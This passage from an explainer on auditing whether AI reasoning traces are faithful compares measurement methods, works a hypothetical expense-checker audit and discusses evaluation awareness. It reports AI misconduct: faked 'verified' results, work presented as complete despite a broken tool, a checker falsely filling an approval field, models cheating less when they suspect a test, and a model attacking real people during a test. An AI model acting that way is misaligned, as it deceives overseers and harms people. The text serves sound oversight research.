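|---|---|---|
| A valid derivation of the right answer | The model had got the question wrong without the user's guess | A run without the guess |
| A plausible argument for "no" | The model also answered "no" to the reverse question | The answer to the reverse question |
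| An equation marked "computed and verified" | The script had set the result directly | The script's code |
| Reasoning that planned to be open about a broken tool | The final response presented the work as complete | The final response, read alongside the reasoning |

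## Whether the methods agree, and how they have been tested

An auditor who runs several of these methods on one model may get very different scores. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran a set of existing faithfulness tests on 11 open models and five tasks. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, these shares of 100 explanations passed:

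| Test | The explanation passes if | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the word | 65% | 58% |
| Biased prompt | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the bias | 1% | 100% |
| Truncation | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Filler | The answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Error insertion | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |
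| Paraphrase | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model, and in the last five tests its answer hardly changed, whatever the researchers did. It therefore got full marks on tests that count a stable answer as a pass and zero on tests that require the answer to change. Llama 2 7B is not a much better test subject, because it got only 32% of these questions right with reasoning, when guessing would get about 33%. There was therefore little successful reasoning for an explanation to describe.

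Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that a model can be self-consistent without being faithful. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness either.

Two tests that disagree about a model could both be right, because the tests cover two senses of faithfulness. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls a trace's faithfulness "explanatory" if the trace reflects how the model decided, and "causal" if the answer also depends on the trace.

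Methods can also disagree about the same traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reanalyzed the 10,276 answers that cues had changed in the earlier experiment. Sonnet had found an acknowledgment of the cue in 69.7% of them, compared with 82.6% for the phrase list and panel together and 74.4% for the phrase list alone. The models' ranking also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve by the phrase list and panel, but seventh by Sonnet's judgment.

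*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two methods agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each method kept its overall acceptance rate but labelled cases independently. For the professor cue, the panel method and Sonnet agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, so pₒ = 0.565. The panel method accepted 97.3% of the traces and Sonnet 53.9%, so pₑ = 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 = 0.537. Kappa is then 0.028/0.463 = 0.06, barely above chance. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the panel method accepted a trace that Sonnet rejected, so the disagreements reflect different standards rather than random error. Young recommends reporting the range of results across several methods.

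Measures of a model's internals can also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues found that concept overlap did not always match the effect of removing the shared concepts, and that the two were negatively correlated in some early layers.

### What to score a method against

To find out which method is right, researchers have to run the methods on a model whose real procedure they know. Nobody knows the real procedure of an ordinary model, so researchers use substitutes. They plant a procedure in a model, edit a model so that they know which of two explanations is true, or ask people to label traces.

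The experiment that trained models to choose condos by hidden weights is an example of planting. An auditor could similarly train an expense checker to approve one hotel chain's bills, then see which methods find the planted fault. But training doesn't install a rule exactly, and the models in the condo experiment adopted their weights only approximately. A preference learned from a few dozen examples may also be represented differently in the model from one that developed in ordinary training, so a method that finds the planted fault could still miss a natural one.

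### Models edited to make one explanation true

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first model. In another task, the models count the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The correct answer is two, but a model edited to class the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also answers two.

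A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) had defined the *diagnosticity* of a measure F as the probability that it does:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

A measure that scored explanations at random would get 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These are their results for reasoning written before the answer, on three of the four tasks:

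| Measure | Fact-checking: Qwen | Fact-checking: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step: Qwen | Multi-step: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Error insertion | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

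Truncation and filler worked fairly well for Qwen on fact-checking, but did worse than chance for Gemma on the same questions. Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure. It always scored slightly above 0.5, and across all four tasks it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of eight cases. No measure significantly beat chance on multi-step questions. When Zaman and Srivastava tried four of the measures on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, the scores did not consistently improve.

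The fourth task, analogies, had no reliable right answer. An edited model should assign a higher probability to the explanation that matches its edit than to the other explanation. Edited models nearly always did this on fact-checking but less than half the time on analogies, so many of the analogy edits had probably failed.

Zaman and Srivastava applied two further measures to explanations given after the answer. Both scored below 0.08 on every task, mostly because of ties. Both measures are scored in whole steps, so they often give the two explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a miss. On Qwen's fact-checking questions, truncation scored 0.03 when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.75 when they used the change in the answer's probability. Auditors should therefore use probabilities when they can get them from the model.

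The main experiments made each edit by putting the new fact in the prompt, and the researchers supplied matching explanations. Scores were generally lower with explanations that Qwen wrote itself, partly because Qwen often failed to mention the edited fact. None of the measures compared an output with C after an edit to a structured field, so the poor scores in the table don't directly apply to F_Strong.

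### Traces that people labelled

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, turned to human readers. Two specialists labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, covering logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. They looked for visible signs such as skipped steps or an explanation that considered only the evidence for one option. The published counts are:

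| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Shen and colleagues measured how well eleven detection methods matched the labels. They used the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that were flagged. Averaged over the four models and four subjects, a language model that judged the whole trace scored 62, error insertion 45, truncation 41 and random guessing 32. A third of the traces were labelled unfaithful, so flagging every trace would score about 49, which is higher than the scores for both error insertion and truncation.

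But the labels favour methods that read the text, because a model judge and a human annotator look for the same signs in it, while an edit test responds to something the annotators couldn't see. The 87 valid derivations that left out the user's guess would probably have passed as faithful here. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that visible signs are a substitute for the model's internal reasoning, which can't be observed. Their annotators' final agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81 or more in every subject), but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle.

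Shen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models write unfaithful reasoning that is harder to detect. Part of the difference probably comes from the F1 score, which falls when fewer traces are unfaithful, even if each one is just as easy to spot. On the mathematics problems, random guessing scored about 39 on the two small open models but only about 12 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Choosing evidence by its errors

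No published test supports one ranking of the methods for every purpose. An auditor can still choose among them by the claim each one tests and the ways it tends to go wrong:

| Evidence | Access needed | Claim tested | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and recomputed output | Saved records and C | The record is well formed and the output agrees with it | The parser can't read a sound record | The model wrote fields to fit its decision |
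| Environment's records | Logs the model can't write | The declared actions took place in order | A harmless change of order | The model made a lookup and ignored the result |
| Pattern of many decisions | Many runs on chosen inputs | Decisions depend on the stated criteria | The fitted model has the wrong form | An exception that no test case covers |
| Edits to fields | Control of the record the model reads | The output follows the written fields | The model overrides an entry that the file contradicts | The original fields were false, and the model follows them |
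| Edits to prose | The same, or the ability to restart the model midway | The answer depends on the reasoning | The model repairs the error, or has a second sufficient reason | An unmentioned cue shaped the reasoning |
| Internal activations | The model's weights, and often labelled cases | The activations contain the coming decision, or changing them alters it | The model doesn't use what the probe reads | The decision is in a form the probe can't read |

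Edits have a further problem that can push the result either way, because an altered trace may change how the model uses its reasoning.

### One checker, every test

Suppose the company runs its expense checker on its own computers and tries everything. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Schema | All 1,000 records valid |
| Recomputing C | Output agrees with the fields in 996 of 1,000 |
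| Finance system's log | Approval lookup before the decision in all 1,000 |
| The 32 test claims, ten runs each | Decision follows the rule in 312 of 320 runs |
| Approval changed to "no" in 100 records with four yeses | Checker rejects 35 |
| Probe before the first field | AUC of 0.96 |

The eight wrong decisions in the fourth row all came from one test claim, a bill from the familiar hotel chain that met every condition except the manager's approval. In eight of ten runs, the checker wrote "manager approved: yes" and approved the claim, although the lookup had returned no approval. It never approved the matching claim from the other hotel. The overall score of 97.5% obscured the fault because only one test claim could reveal it. Recomputing C did not detect the fault because the false field agreed with the decision.

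The edited fields contradict the lookup result in the prompt, so the auditor removes that result and repeats the edits. Rejections rise only from 35 to 38, so the conflict explains little of the failure.

Rejected claims with one "no" get about the same probe score as those with three, which suggests that the probe detects a decision and not just four separate facts. The auditor also compares the probe with the first round of edits, where the checker kept its approval in 60 of the 70 records where the probe was most confident and in 5 of the other 30.

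The auditor can report that the checker favours this chain when approval is missing, and that it fills in a field falsely when it does so. If a manager corrects a field, the decision may not change. On most claims, the checker also appears to decide before it fills in the form. The auditor infers this from the probe and the edits together, as neither would support it alone.

The fields may matter in some cases, because 35 decisions did follow the edit. The results also don't show that the chain's past bills were improper. Most may have had approval, which someone has to look up. The company can let ordinary code fill in the approval field and apply C without waiting for a fuller explanation.

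### How many cases to test

If a checker breaks its rule in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent random cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a checker breaks the rule in 5% of cases, the chance that a sample of 59 contains no violations is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. An auditor who finds no violations in 59 cases can therefore rule out a rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 clean cases, and 0.1% or more takes 2,995. If one violation turns up, ruling out a rate of 5% or more requires a total sample size of 93, fixed in advance.

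The result covers only the kind of case the auditor sampled, so a test of 59 hotel bills provides no evidence about conference fees. Even a random sample of all claims can miss an important group. If large bills from senior staff make up 2% of claims, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a separate sample from each group where a violation would be serious.

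The cases also have to be independent. Running one claim 59 times shows only how the checker handles that claim, and running 59 near-identical bills from one conference is little more informative. The calculation also assumes the test catches every violation. If it catches only half, 59 clean results rule out a rate of 10%, not 5%. Nobody knows how many violations most faithfulness measures miss, so the calculation is much safer for a recomputed C than for a probe.

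### When the model suspects a test

Sampling also assumes that the checker treats the auditor's claims as it treats real ones, which is a less safe assumption when models can recognise a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one evaluation, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

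A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so the 96% isn't a rate of altered behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured greatly raised or lowered its success, depending on whether the stated objective was correct. An audit can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

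Models can also behave better when told they are being tested, as auditors fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line hinted at what the test measured.

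A violation in a test deserves more weight than a clean result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

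Of these methods, edit tests are the ones the expense checker is most likely to detect as tests. A field that contradicts the file looks artificial, and so do 32 tidy claims that differ in one fact at a time. The auditor can build test claims from real ones, keeping their usual clutter, and avoid wording that reveals the purpose. Recomputing C and reading the finance system's log both work on live claims, so there is no test for the checker to detect. If the checker's output disagrees with its fields in 0.4% of live records and 4% of comparable test records, the auditor shouldn't assume the other test results hold for live claims until someone has explained the difference.
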